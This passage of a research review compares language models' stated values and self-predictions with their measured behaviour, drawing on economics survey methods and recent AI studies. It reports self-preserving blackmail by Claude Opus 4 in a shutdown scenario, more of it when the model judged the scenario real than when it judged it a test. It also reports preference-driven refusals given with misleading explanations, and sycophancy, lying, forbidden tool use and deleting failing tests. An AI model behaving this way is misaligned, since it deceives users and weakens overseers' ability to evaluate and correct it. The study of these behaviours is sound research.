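The closest test on language models is *Mind the Gap* by Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly titled study of tool calls. Mahajan's team got each model's stated ranking by asking 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems in high-stakes jobs, such as monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers turned these results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

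They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of values and d is how many places apart a value stands in the two rankings. With 16 values, this is 1 − Σd²/680. A ρ of .2 means that a value's two positions typically differ by about six places, and a ρ of .7 by between three and four. (Unrelated rankings differ by about six and a half.)

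In the first version of the test, the models had to pick a side both when comparing values and in the dilemmas, and the correlations varied widely between models. In the second version, the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values, and the researchers left those answers out of the stated ranking. The correlations rose markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B, ρ went from about .2 to about .7.

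This makes sense if many forced answers are close to arbitrary. A model with no leaning between privacy and justice still has to name one, and its answer may depend on the order of the options or a detail of the wording. That answer counts as much in the ranking as a choice between two values the model treats very differently. Leaving out the arbitrary answers removes noise from the ranking, just as ignoring yes answers that people are unsure of removes noise from a survey.

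Some of the gain could come from the wording of the questions. The forced version reproduced an earlier protocol, which has questions such as which of two values is more important to uphold. The questions with four options ask which value should take priority when the two conflict, and this wording fits dilemmas better because dilemmas are conflicts. If the researchers changed the wording and the options together, the compatibility principle would predict some improvement from the wording alone.

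The higher correlation also covers fewer cases. Even the most decisive model answered "equal" or "depends" in 48 percent of its comparisons, and some models did so almost every time. The ranking now uses only the comparisons where the model chose one option, which are probably the easiest to get right. It leaves out the close cases, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a model with patients' records.

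In the third version, models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, and for many of them the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B said "equal" in about 70 percent. When a model declines to choose in 98 percent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices are left to rank 16 values, and a few odd decisions can rearrange the whole order. The dilemmas it does decide may also be unusual ones, in which one action is plainly bad for reasons that have little to do with the two values. The low correlations therefore don't mean that the models' stated values were false.

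The same permission had opposite effects because it removed noise from the self-report in one case and most of the information from the criterion in the other. The second version is more useful for predicting conduct, since an agent with a patient's file either sends it or doesn't. But agents can sometimes ask a user or hand over to a person, and a forced choice hides how often they would.

More capable models had higher correlations in the second version (ρ = .58 across 16 models with a published capability score), but not in the other two. With so few models and several such tests, this result is tentative and needs further testing.

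Mahajan and colleagues argue that researchers should model neutral answers instead of discarding them. One way would be to treat "depends" as a prediction of the model's choices. A model that answers "depends" when asked about privacy and justice should choose privacy in some dilemmas and justice in others, while a model that answers "privacy" should choose it nearly every time. If both models choose privacy equally often, "depends" carries no information.

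### Signing an oath

In Jacquemet and colleagues' auction, each participant in the oath group first met alone with an experimenter, who offered a form headed "Solemn Oath". By signing it, the participant would "swear upon my honour" to tell the truth and give honest answers throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary and didn't affect payment, and participants decided before being told what the experiment was about. Seventeen of the 18 signed.

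The researchers expected this to work because people like to act consistently with what they have already done, especially if they did it freely and in front of others. They cite a 1966 experiment in which Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes cataloging household products. Among women who had been asked a few days earlier to answer some questions about soap, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who had not been called before.

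Participants then bid in a second-price auction to adopt a dolphin through a donation to the World Wide Fund for Nature. Each row of the table covers 18 people who bid in five rounds.

| Condition | Average bid | Median bid | Bids above the person's earnings that day | Bids of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | €17.43 | €19.50 | 48% | 0% |
| Hypothetical, oath | €11.46 | €10.00 | 19% | 1% |
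| Hypothetical, warning | €9.34 | €5.75 | 14% | 0% |
| Hypothetical, oath and warning | €6.99 | €5.75 | 1% | 2% |
| Real | €2.98 | €1.00 | 0% | 27% |

The oath closed about 41 percent of the gap between the average hypothetical and real bids, the warning 56 percent, and the two together 72 percent. Jacquemet and colleagues argue that real bids may be too low, because people who feel trapped in an auction bid zero to get out of it. They say people's true values could therefore be closer to the bids under oath. But even without the zeros, the average real bid is about €4.06, and the average under oath is nearly three times as high.

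They also conclude that the oath makes people more willing to tell the truth, while the warning only informs them. The data are not sufficient to support this, because the average bid with both oath and warning was not significantly lower than with the warning alone (p = .24), and bids with the oath alone did not differ significantly from bids with the warning alone.

Better evidence comes from a second auction, in which the experimenters assigned each item a resale value and therefore knew the honest bid. For the least valuable item, hypothetical bids averaged 145 percent of its value without an oath and 110 percent with one. For the most valuable item, they averaged about 101 percent either way. The oath therefore lowered bids that were too high and left accurate ones about the same, as a correction should. Bids made with real money averaged 159 percent for the least valuable item, further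 from its value than hypothetical bids under oath. Each group again had only 18 people, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more.

The oath worked less well in the dolphin referendum. Hypothetical yes votes fell from 61.0 percent to 49.3 percent, compared with 22.3 percent when people really had to pay. The fall closed 30 percent of the gap but was not statistically significant (p = .125). Real yes votes also fell under oath, from 22.3 to 15.0 percent. That fall could be chance too, but people who already face a real payment should have little overstatement to correct, so the oath may have made people warier of saying yes in general. When both groups took the oath, the gap between hypothetical and real votes was 34 points, against 39 without it.

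### Holding a model to its word

The search that found no cheap talk script for models found no oath either. A researcher could easily have a model write "I swear to answer honestly" before a questionnaire, but it's unclear what this would add. People who sign an oath know they signed it and may feel uncomfortable breaking it. For a model, the oath is more text in the session, and it would probably act like an instruction to be honest. Neither an oath nor an instruction would correct a self-description that is wrong because the model doesn't know how it behaves.

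*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) comes closest to testing an oath. It compares models' statements under pressure with their answers when asked plainly for their beliefs, and it tests two interventions meant to make them more honest. No model in its main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Larger models were more accurate about facts but not consistently more honest. An instruction might well help with this kind of lying, where the model has the right answer available and gives a different one. It might not help a model predict its own conduct, because the right answer may not be available to the model.

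Mahajan and colleagues tried to make models act on their earlier answers. They put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its standing instructions, with a definition of each value, and told the model always to choose the action backed by the higher-ranked value. Then they ran the dilemmas again. An oath has the opposite aim, since it is supposed to bring people's answers into line with their conduct.

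The instructions did not work reliably. A few small models, including Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many models got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. Earlier research by Liu and colleagues found that such instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values and about 4 percent with six. Sixteen values may be too many to apply in strict order.

The scoring also limits how well a model can do. Suppose truthfulness ranks first and creativity last, and both favor the same action in one dilemma. A model that follows this ranking chooses that action because of truthfulness, but the scoring also gives creativity a win. If the two often favor the same action, creativity will finish well above last place, and the correlation will be below 1 even though the model followed its instructions perfectly. This doesn't explain why some models did worse than before, since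 the scoring was the same both times.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because a model that followed its own ranking when given it in the instructions might have followed someone else's just as well. To check, a researcher would have to give the model a different model's ranking in some sessions and compare the results.

### Making the answer count

Economists can also give people a real reason to answer truthfully by telling them that officials will use the results, or by making one of several votes binding. A field experiment by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau suggested that this works only if people believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing the outcome.

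Cummings and Osborne tested a method that probably works partly in this way. People voted hypothetically on one cause, then voted on it for real, then voted hypothetically on a second cause. The researchers expected people who had just seen a hypothetical vote become real to treat the next one as though it might become real too. For the Albuquerque guide, 22.4 percent voted yes in that final vote, compared with 46.4 percent in an ordinary hypothetical vote and 29.7 percent in a real one. For land in Georgia, the corresponding figures were 28.2, 42.6 and 25.3 percent.

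The method did about as well as the warning, without telling anyone which way people usually err. People may have suspected that a real vote would follow, or they may have learned from the first cause how differently they felt once they might have to pay. The second explanation would be more useful, because the method could then still work when people are certain that they won't have to pay.

Consequences don't always produce honest answers. Jacquemet and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, and cite an auction experiment by Shogren and Tadevosyan in which any uncertainty about whether the result would take effect led people to bid something other than an item's assigned value. The 95 percent reduction in Crane's account also calls for caution, because Crane describes the technique as emphasizing the importance of honest answers. That is closer to an appeal, which respondents can ignore,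 than to a consequence.

The equivalent for a language model is to let its answer decide something, such as which of two jobs it does next. Just telling the model that its answer matters would have the same drawbacks as a warning, because it too adds a sentence to the prompt. Researchers have begun to attach stakes to models' choices, but a model has no budget, and nobody knows whether it loses anything by answering carelessly.

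The sequence of votes is easier to copy. A researcher could ask an agent how often it would delete a failing test, run the job, and show it the count next to its prediction. The researcher would then ask about a different act, such as reporting work it hadn't done, and measure that in separate sessions. The study should include some agents that predicted more deletions than they made, so that the feedback doesn't push every prediction in the same direction. If the feedback taught the agents something about themselves, their next predictions should be closer to what they do. If they only learned to raise or lower their numbers, the new predictions would move in the direction of the last correction, whether or not that made them more accurate.

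## Language models' stated preferences when something depends on the choice

Economists can measure hypothetical bias because one group in the experiment really pays. Many studies that report a gap between a language model's values and its actions have no such group. They ask the model what it values, then ask what it would do in an invented scenario where its choice has no real consequences. They call the second answer a revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from choices.

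### Actions that are only sentences

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a large test of this kind on seven models. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. In each scenario they tested 56 values, including loyalty, creativity and social power. In one task, a model rated how much it agreed with a value in a scenario such as health in Nigeria. In a separate task, it chose between two descriptions of behavior, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. They asked each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

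A language model wrote the descriptions, and 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90. One description of social power begins, "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit," but a chatbot has no family and doesn't choose doctors. People who report their own behavior may misremember or exaggerate, but whether they exercised last week is a fact, so their report can be right or wrong. The model's choice doesn't refer to any act, so the second task is another questionnaire about values in a different format.

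The descriptions also express more than one value. For work in India, a model that had rejected social power chose a description of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks effectively and keeps everyone to the project's deadlines. Shen and colleagues think this choice may threaten people's autonomy, but the model could just as well have chosen it for the competent management it describes.

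How large the gap looks depends heavily on the scoring.

| Model | Rejects the value but picks the action expressing it | Endorses the value but picks the action rejecting it | Mismatches out of 7,392 | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 729 | 415 | 15.5% | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 203 | 903 | 15.0% | .41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,385 | 36 | 19.2% | .18 |

The F1 score, which Shen and colleagues call the alignment rate, is

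F1 = 2b / (2b + m),

where b is the number of cases in which both answers reject the value and m is the number of mismatches. Cases where both answers endorse the value don't count, although they make up most of the data. Working back from the published figures, GPT-4o mini rejected the value in both tasks about 740 times and endorsed it in both about 5,500 times. Counting the endorsements instead of the rejections would raise its score from .56 to about .91, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from .18 to about .89. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about .3.

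The higher scores would be misleading too, because a model that endorses nearly everything will give matching ratings and actions by default. A correlation avoids both problems. Calculated from the counts, it is roughly .5 for GPT-4o mini and .25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo also shows a large level error. It rejected values about 1,500 times when rating them, but chose the rejecting action fewer than 200 times.

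*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models favored in answer to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The share of answers favoring a principle changed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the general questions aren't about the model. One is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. Someone who thinks most people care more about looks can choose Veronica without contradicting themselves.

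Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the test that follows, the model must choose between "he" and "she" for a nurse. A single forced answer can't reveal a stereotype the way a pattern across many jobs could.

Both studies show that a model's general statements poorly predict its answers about particular cases. To find out which of the two, if either, predicts what the model does, researchers would have to compare both with its actions.

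### When advice is the act

A chatbot's advice can affect what users do, so recommending where to donate is conduct in a way that choosing a sentence about an imaginary family isn't. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, tested whether models' preferences predict this kind of behavior. They used five leading models from two developers, which they don't name, and 72 entities that might receive a donation. Each model chose its preferred entity from all 2,556 possible pairs, five times over, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. In separate sessions, a simulated user then asked for help without mentioning the model's preferences.

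| Behavior | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | .80 to .91 in all five |
| More refusals to give donation advice about less-preferred entities | .57 to .83 in all five |
| Higher accuracy on reading questions when a preferred entity benefits | .64 and .55 in two models, −.24 in one, no clear link in two |
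| More refusals of reading questions when a less-preferred entity benefits | .69 in one model, −.54 in one, no clear link in one; two never refused |

The first correlation is so high partly because the request for advice nearly restates the preference question, since both asked the model to pick one of the same two entities. The pairwise preferences matched this advice slightly better than they matched the models' own direct rankings of 36 of the entities (.91 to .92), so the shared format probably helped. The request also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. Still, users who ask such questions would get advice that follows the model's preferences, without any way of knowing it.

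The refusals are stronger evidence, because the user never asked for them. The models' explanations also changed with the entity. When three of the models declined to advise on the entities they liked most, they explained 96 to 99 percent of the time that the decision was personal. For the entities they liked least, they gave this explanation 51 to 61 percent of the time and appealed to neutrality much more often. A user who read only the explanation would not learn that the refusal was related to the model's preferences.

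Slama and colleagues also tested whether models work harder for entities they prefer. In this test, the user was in a competition and would donate the prize to a named entity if the model answered a reading question correctly. The model with the highest correlation between preference and accuracy, .64, got 88.9 percent right for the entities it liked least and 89.5 percent for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions removes so much noise that accuracy can track preference even when the differences are too small for a user to notice.

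On longer tasks that used tools, no model did measurably better for its five favorite entities than for the five it liked least. But each model made only 1,325 attempts per group on general assistant tasks and 400 on cybersecurity puzzles. If half the attempts succeeded, chance alone could produce differences of about 4 and 7 percentage points, so neither test could have detected an effect as small as the one on reading questions. Slama and colleagues also call these tests underpowered.

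### Preferred outcomes as prizes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for differences in models' effort on tasks where trying harder makes more difference. They explain in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, that urging models to try harder had not raised their scores on standard tests of science, math and coding. The urging did improve their essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and incident postmortems, which are reports on what went wrong in a technical failure.

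Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of people or animals. The researchers used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices not used to make them. The models then wrote entries for imaginary competitions in which a sponsor would fund a prize, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. Each comparison was between an entry written for a prize in the top third of the model's ranking and one for a prize in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

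| First entry | Second entry | Share won by the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Model urged to make its best effort | No such urging | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| Model called "world-class" | Model called "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

Urging the models on with a few sentences of encouragement had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a prize they preferred had no clear effect in any. The prizes may have had some effect, but it would have to be small by comparison. A wider gap between the two prizes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers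 tried it.

A consequence described in a prompt can affect a model's work. In the same competition, entries got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research into weapons against particular ethnic groups. This makes it less likely that models ignored the other prizes just because the prompt told them to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the sponsor. Models may do worse for outcomes they reject without doing better for outcomes they favor, though training against helping with harm could produce the same result without the models weighing outcomes at all.

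Both studies found that preferences predicted what models chose or recommended, but barely predicted the quality of their work, if at all. The studies differ over the two models whose reading accuracy rose slightly for preferred entities. Zhou and Ackerman tested different tasks and probably different models, and an effect that small could easily fall within their margin of error.

### The costs behind a diagnosis

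Zhou and Ackerman's result might seem to show that stated preferences fail where choices would succeed, but their rankings already came from choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared choices with statements more directly. They gave four models simplified patient records and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Let p be the probability of illness, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed illness and D the cost of deferring. The expected costs are then

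(1 − p)F for diagnosing the illness, pM for ruling it out, and D for deferring.

Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent probability of illness and treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm (M = 4, F = 1). The expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness and 1.2 for ruling it out. The model should defer if the loss from deferring (D) is 0.5, and diagnose if it is 0.9. With enough decisions at different probabilities, researchers can estimate the ratios M/F and D/F that best fit the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues also asked each model to state its ratios, then counted how many decisions each set of ratios could explain.

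| Model | Decisions matching the stated costs | Decisions matching the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

Guessing at random among three options would match 33 percent of the time, so the first model's stated costs did worse than chance. The models also exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

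The inferred costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues appear to have tested them on the same decisions they used to infer them. Testing on new cases might lower the scores only a little, since there were only two ratios to estimate. A more serious concern is that some models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero would match nearly all of those decisions, however the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

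A better test is whether the inferred costs predict the effect of a change. Yamin and colleagues instructed models to use particular costs and used the inferred ones to predict how much each instruction would improve the models' decisions. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at .56. When they instead gave the models the true probability of illness, the correlation was −.26. A stated probability seems to have changed how the models weighed the outcomes as well as what they believed, because the models deferred less even when given a probability they had produced themselves in another session.

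The compatibility principle explains these results better than a contrast between statements and choices. How closely the question resembles the act seems to matter more than whether the preference was stated or chosen. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, choices between outcomes predicted other choices between outcomes but not the quality of an essay. Slama and colleagues found that preferences between entities predicted advice about those entities much better than they predicted accuracy on reading questions. The format of the answer also matters, as Mahajan and colleagues found when they let models answer "depends".

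### Bets for tokens, processors and pensions

The prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's study went to pandas and strangers, and a model might respond more to a prize of its own. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble worth ten tokens on average. Their study, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, measured the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. On their scale, a model that only compares averages switches to the sure amount at about 9.5, and a more cautious model switches lower.

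In the first condition, the tokens could not be exchanged for anything, and the prompt changed only who would receive them. Four models did not distinguish between recipients. Others made more careful choices for a person than for themselves. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens for itself and 7.98 for a person, and Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 and 7.76, respectively.

The second condition linked the tokens to a consequence. More tokens would bring the model, or another AI system, extra GPU cores (the processors that run such systems) or stronger "steering" toward helpful behavior. For a person, each token was worth $10. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a clear shift, and 18 of those were toward caution.

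Language models can reproduce a human response to real stakes when nothing is at stake. People tend to become more cautious when a bet is real, and also when it is larger, especially if the money is real. Mikaelson and colleagues found that four leading models also grew more cautious as imaginary dollar bets rose from $10 to $10 million. The discount that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted in exchange for certainty rose from 10 to 24 percent. The models' caution with GPU cores therefore doesn't establish that they took the cores seriously. The cores were only words in the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues write that the token game makes no attempt to convince a model that anyone will deliver the payoffs.

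Some of the shifts may also have little to do with consequences. Another part of the study added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as one about a financial adviser reviewing the answer. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied by about 0.9 tokens across most of these versions, so a small change after a sentence about GPU cores is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.8 Flash's switching point hardly moved with these additions, but it came 0.67 tokens earlier when a person would receive money. Gemini therefore seems to have responded to the meaning of the sentence about money, whether or not it treated the money as real.

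The third condition replaced the tokens with detailed situations. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a steady return and one that might do much better or worse. In most situations most models still chose the higher average, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13. These situations differ from the token game in more than realism. A pension fund, for example, has legal duties and promised payments, and a bad decade hurts retired teachers more than a good one helps them. A model may become more cautious because of these facts, even if it knows the fund is invented.

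In one situation about its own independence, Claude Opus 5 accepted a rule allowing it to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, instead of a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. On the benchmark this counts as extreme caution, because the gamble averages 45. But that score relies on the assumption that more independence is better. If the model's explanation is accurate, the higher average is no reason to gamble. Researchers who offer a model GPU cores have the same problem, because they don't know whether the model wants the cores.

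Mikaelson and colleagues "remain agnostic" about whether any model treated any of these choices as having actual consequences, and add that it is unclear what treating a task as real would mean for a language model. That caution is justified, but researchers could give the idea a practical definition, in which a model treats a test as real if it behaves as it does in ordinary use under the same conditions. Testing this would require records from ordinary use.

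### Doubting that the scenario is real

Surveys are consequential only for people who believe that their answers count, and this belief may matter for models too. A model that doesn't respond to a prize may not care about the outcome, or it may doubt that the sponsor exists, and Zhou and Ackerman's null result fits either explanation.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude, provides evidence that doubts about whether a situation is real affect a model's behavior. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 manage email for a fictional company. The model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. The researchers had the model consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5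 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was a test.

The runs were grouped by the model's own stated conclusion about whether the story was real, so the difference between the groups may not be entirely due to belief. The same reasoning that leads a model to notice an implausible plot might also lead it to refuse blackmail. The stated conclusion is also a self-report, and writing it may have changed what the model did next. A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning runs to more or less believable versions of the same story.

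If the belief does cause the difference, it could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models would both blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs they thought were real and 6.5 percent of runs they thought were tests. If the first thinks it is being tested in 20 percent of runs and the second in 80 percent, they will blackmail in about 45 percent and 16 percent of runs, respectively. A developer would judge the second model much safer, although both would behave identically whenever they thought the situation was real.

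More recent evidence is more limited. When a reader suggested that models could tell the writing competitions were fake, the researchers replied in the discussion under *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the story at face value. Two other language models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, assessed the reasoning. This makes doubt a less likely explanation of the null result but doesn't rule it out, because the main experiment ran with reasoning turned off and a model can treat a prompt as an exercise without writing that down. The researchers also didn't compare the quality of entries written with and without suspicion, the kind of comparison Anthropic's researchers made for blackmail.

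The paper also argues that models would have ignored the harmful prizes if they had thought the competition was fake. That doesn't follow, because a model trained to avoid helping with weapons may write a worse essay whenever weapons appear in the prompt, even if it thinks the competition is fake.

### Stakes without a budget

Language models can imitate people's sensitivity to price without having any money of their own. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, models chose rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, but the prompt described a user who relied on the model for every decision and would pay the bill. For some small models, the method implied that they preferred higher prices. These results can show whether a booking assistant will overspend, but they don't measure what the model itself would give up.

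Delivering the prize would not solve this. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same prompt twice and donates the promised money only after the second run. The donation comes after the model has answered, so it can't have affected the answer. People in an experiment also have to rely on a promise at first, but they can see the cash, and after a few rounds they know whether the experimenter pays. A model that starts each session without memories of earlier ones can't learn this unless the prompt includes evidence of past payments, and that evidence is also only text.

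Researchers can still make something scarce within a session. Suppose a coding agent has 40 tool calls for a job, and software enforces the limit, so it applies whether or not the agent cares about anything. Each call the agent uses to check its work leaves one fewer for repairs, and it can see how many remain. Before the job, in a separate session, the researcher could ask the agent how many calls it would use for checking, and afterward compare the answer with the log.

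This improves the measure of behavior, but the agent still has no reason to answer the earlier question carefully, because a wrong forecast has no consequences for it. The researcher could make the answer binding by allowing exactly as many checks as the agent requested. But then the answer would determine the behavior, so a match between them would not show how well the agent predicts its own free choices.

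Real stakes therefore aren't yet a usable way to make language models' self-reports more truthful. They work on people because people care about the possible losses and believe they are real, and nobody has shown that a model does either. It is still useful to compare models' self-reports with behavior that can affect the world, such as sending a message, changing a file or advising a user, even if the model has nothing of its own to lose.

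## Predicting oneself and predicting others

It is hard to give a language model real stakes, but one remedy from human research doesn't need them. Researchers ask people what others would do instead of what they themselves would do, because there is evidence that people overestimate how well they will behave and predict other people's behavior more accurately.

### Daffodils, ballots and spilled puzzles

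Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. If every student in a class predicted perfectly, their predictions about themselves would have the same average as their predictions about one another, so some of these predictions must be wrong. People could be too cynical about others or too kind to themselves. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) settled which by comparing both kinds of prediction with what people did. Dunning (2013) gives the figures in *The paradox of knowing*.

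| Act | Said they would | Predicted of peers | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students overestimated their own good conduct by 23 to 40 percentage points and other people's by 3 to 13.

These are errors in the overall level of people's predictions, so people might still know better than anyone else whether they are among the likely voters. Dunning reports that their advantage is slight. In one voting study, people's predictions about themselves correlated .51 with whether they voted, while predictions by strangers who had read five facts about each person's view of the election correlated .48. People who know someone well sometimes predict better than the person does. For example, roommates and parents predict how long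 a student's romance will last more accurately than the student does.

Dunning thinks people understand how circumstances constrain others but believe that their own intentions will decide what they do. In one experiment, students imagined a research assistant spilling a box of puzzle pieces. They thought they would be about 90 percent likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72 percent of other students to help when alone and 50 percent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 percent helped when alone and 23 percent in a group. The students were too optimistic about others in both situations, but they predicted the size of the drop quite well, even though they expected no drop in their own helping.

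Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict their own behavior better when they consider their personal base rate, meaning how often they have done something before.

People know some things about themselves that others can't see. Dunning notes that many college students have private reservations about heavy drinking but don't realize that their classmates share them. Predictions about others can therefore go wrong when people hide what they feel.

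### Asking what other people would pay

Economists have turned this finding into a survey method. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *An Inferred Valuation Method*, argue that some survey bias arises because people enjoy saying they would pay for a good cause. They propose asking respondents to predict what others would pay, since people get little pleasure from saying that someone else would pay. A laboratory experiment supported the method.

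A second paper, *Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009), compared laboratory answers with behavior in the field. People in the laboratory overstated their preferences for familiar goods with a moral appeal but understated them for an unfamiliar good with little moral appeal. In some cases the conventional method gave values more than twice as high as Lusk and Norwood's inferred values. A lower value isn't automatically better, though, and a method that only removes self-flattery wouldn't correct the understatement.

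The method also depends on how well respondents know what others value. Suppose a town of 1,000 households plans a wetland reserve. The reserve is worth $60 to each of 100 birdwatching households and $5 to each of the others, for an average of $10.50. If everyone infers this average correctly, the town has the figure it needs to decide whether to build the reserve. But a birdwatcher whose friends are all birdwatchers may infer $40, and a survey sent mainly to people like her will greatly overestimate the average.

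Even correct answers lose information. If the reserve sold annual passes for $50, all 100 birdwatching households would gain by buying one. But if everybody answered $10.50, the answers would suggest that no one would gain from buying a pass.

A researcher can also ask both questions and compare the answers. In *Using inferred valuation to quantify survey and social desirability bias*, Entem, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2022) asked people how they would vote on helping species at risk and how they thought others would vote, to separate the wish to look good from other survey biases. The difference between the answers measures that wish only if respondents resemble the people they are predicting, since a birdwatcher who says she would pay more than her neighbors may be right.

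### Nine tests and a prediction for each situation

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the same idea on language models. They used nine tests of behavior and 12 model entries from six developers. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six came from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered with reasoning on and with it off.

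Each test covers many situations, which in the sycophancy test are exam subjects such as law or physics. The model answers multiple-choice questions in each subject, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer. They also ask the model to predict in how many "situations like this" out of 100 it would change its answer. They correlate these predictions with the measured rates across the 23 subjects reserved for the final analysis. The correlation tests whether the model can predict in which subjects it gives in most often. A model that gives the same prediction for every subject scores zero.

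In a more informative version, the researchers showed the model each exact test item, asked it to predict its own outcome, and averaged these predictions for each subject. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well each model's behavior matched the other models' answers about themselves and the other models' measured behavior.

| Behavior measured | Own report from a description | Own prediction from exact items | "AI agents in general", exact items | Other models' answers about themselves, exact items | Other models' behavior |
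|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .29 | .31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | .00 | .06 | .43 | .28 | .46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | .06 | .43 | .40 | .62 | .83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | .03 | .37 | .43 | .43 | .67 |
| Picking an answer it believes is wrong to gain points | .02 | .29 | .38 | .53 | .89 |
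| Changing an airline booking against policy | .01 | .11 | −.09 | .24 | −.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | .08 | .22 | .02 | .21 | .38 |
| Lying under pressure | .08 | .20 | .37 | .17 | .73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | .19 | .18 | .27 | .32 | .30 |
| Average | .04 | .24 | .28 | .35 | .53 |

Models' self-reports were almost useless when the models had only a description of the task. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0 percent of the time in every exam subject. Showing models the exact items raised the average correlation between their predictions and their behavior from .04 to .24, consistent with the compatibility principle.

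A model's behavior in similar situations was also a poor predictor of its behavior on the original tests. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions and measured behavior in those. Behavior in the new scenarios correlated only .14 with behavior on the original tests, although the correlation was much higher (.56) for blackmail and the other severe acts.

### The best possible score

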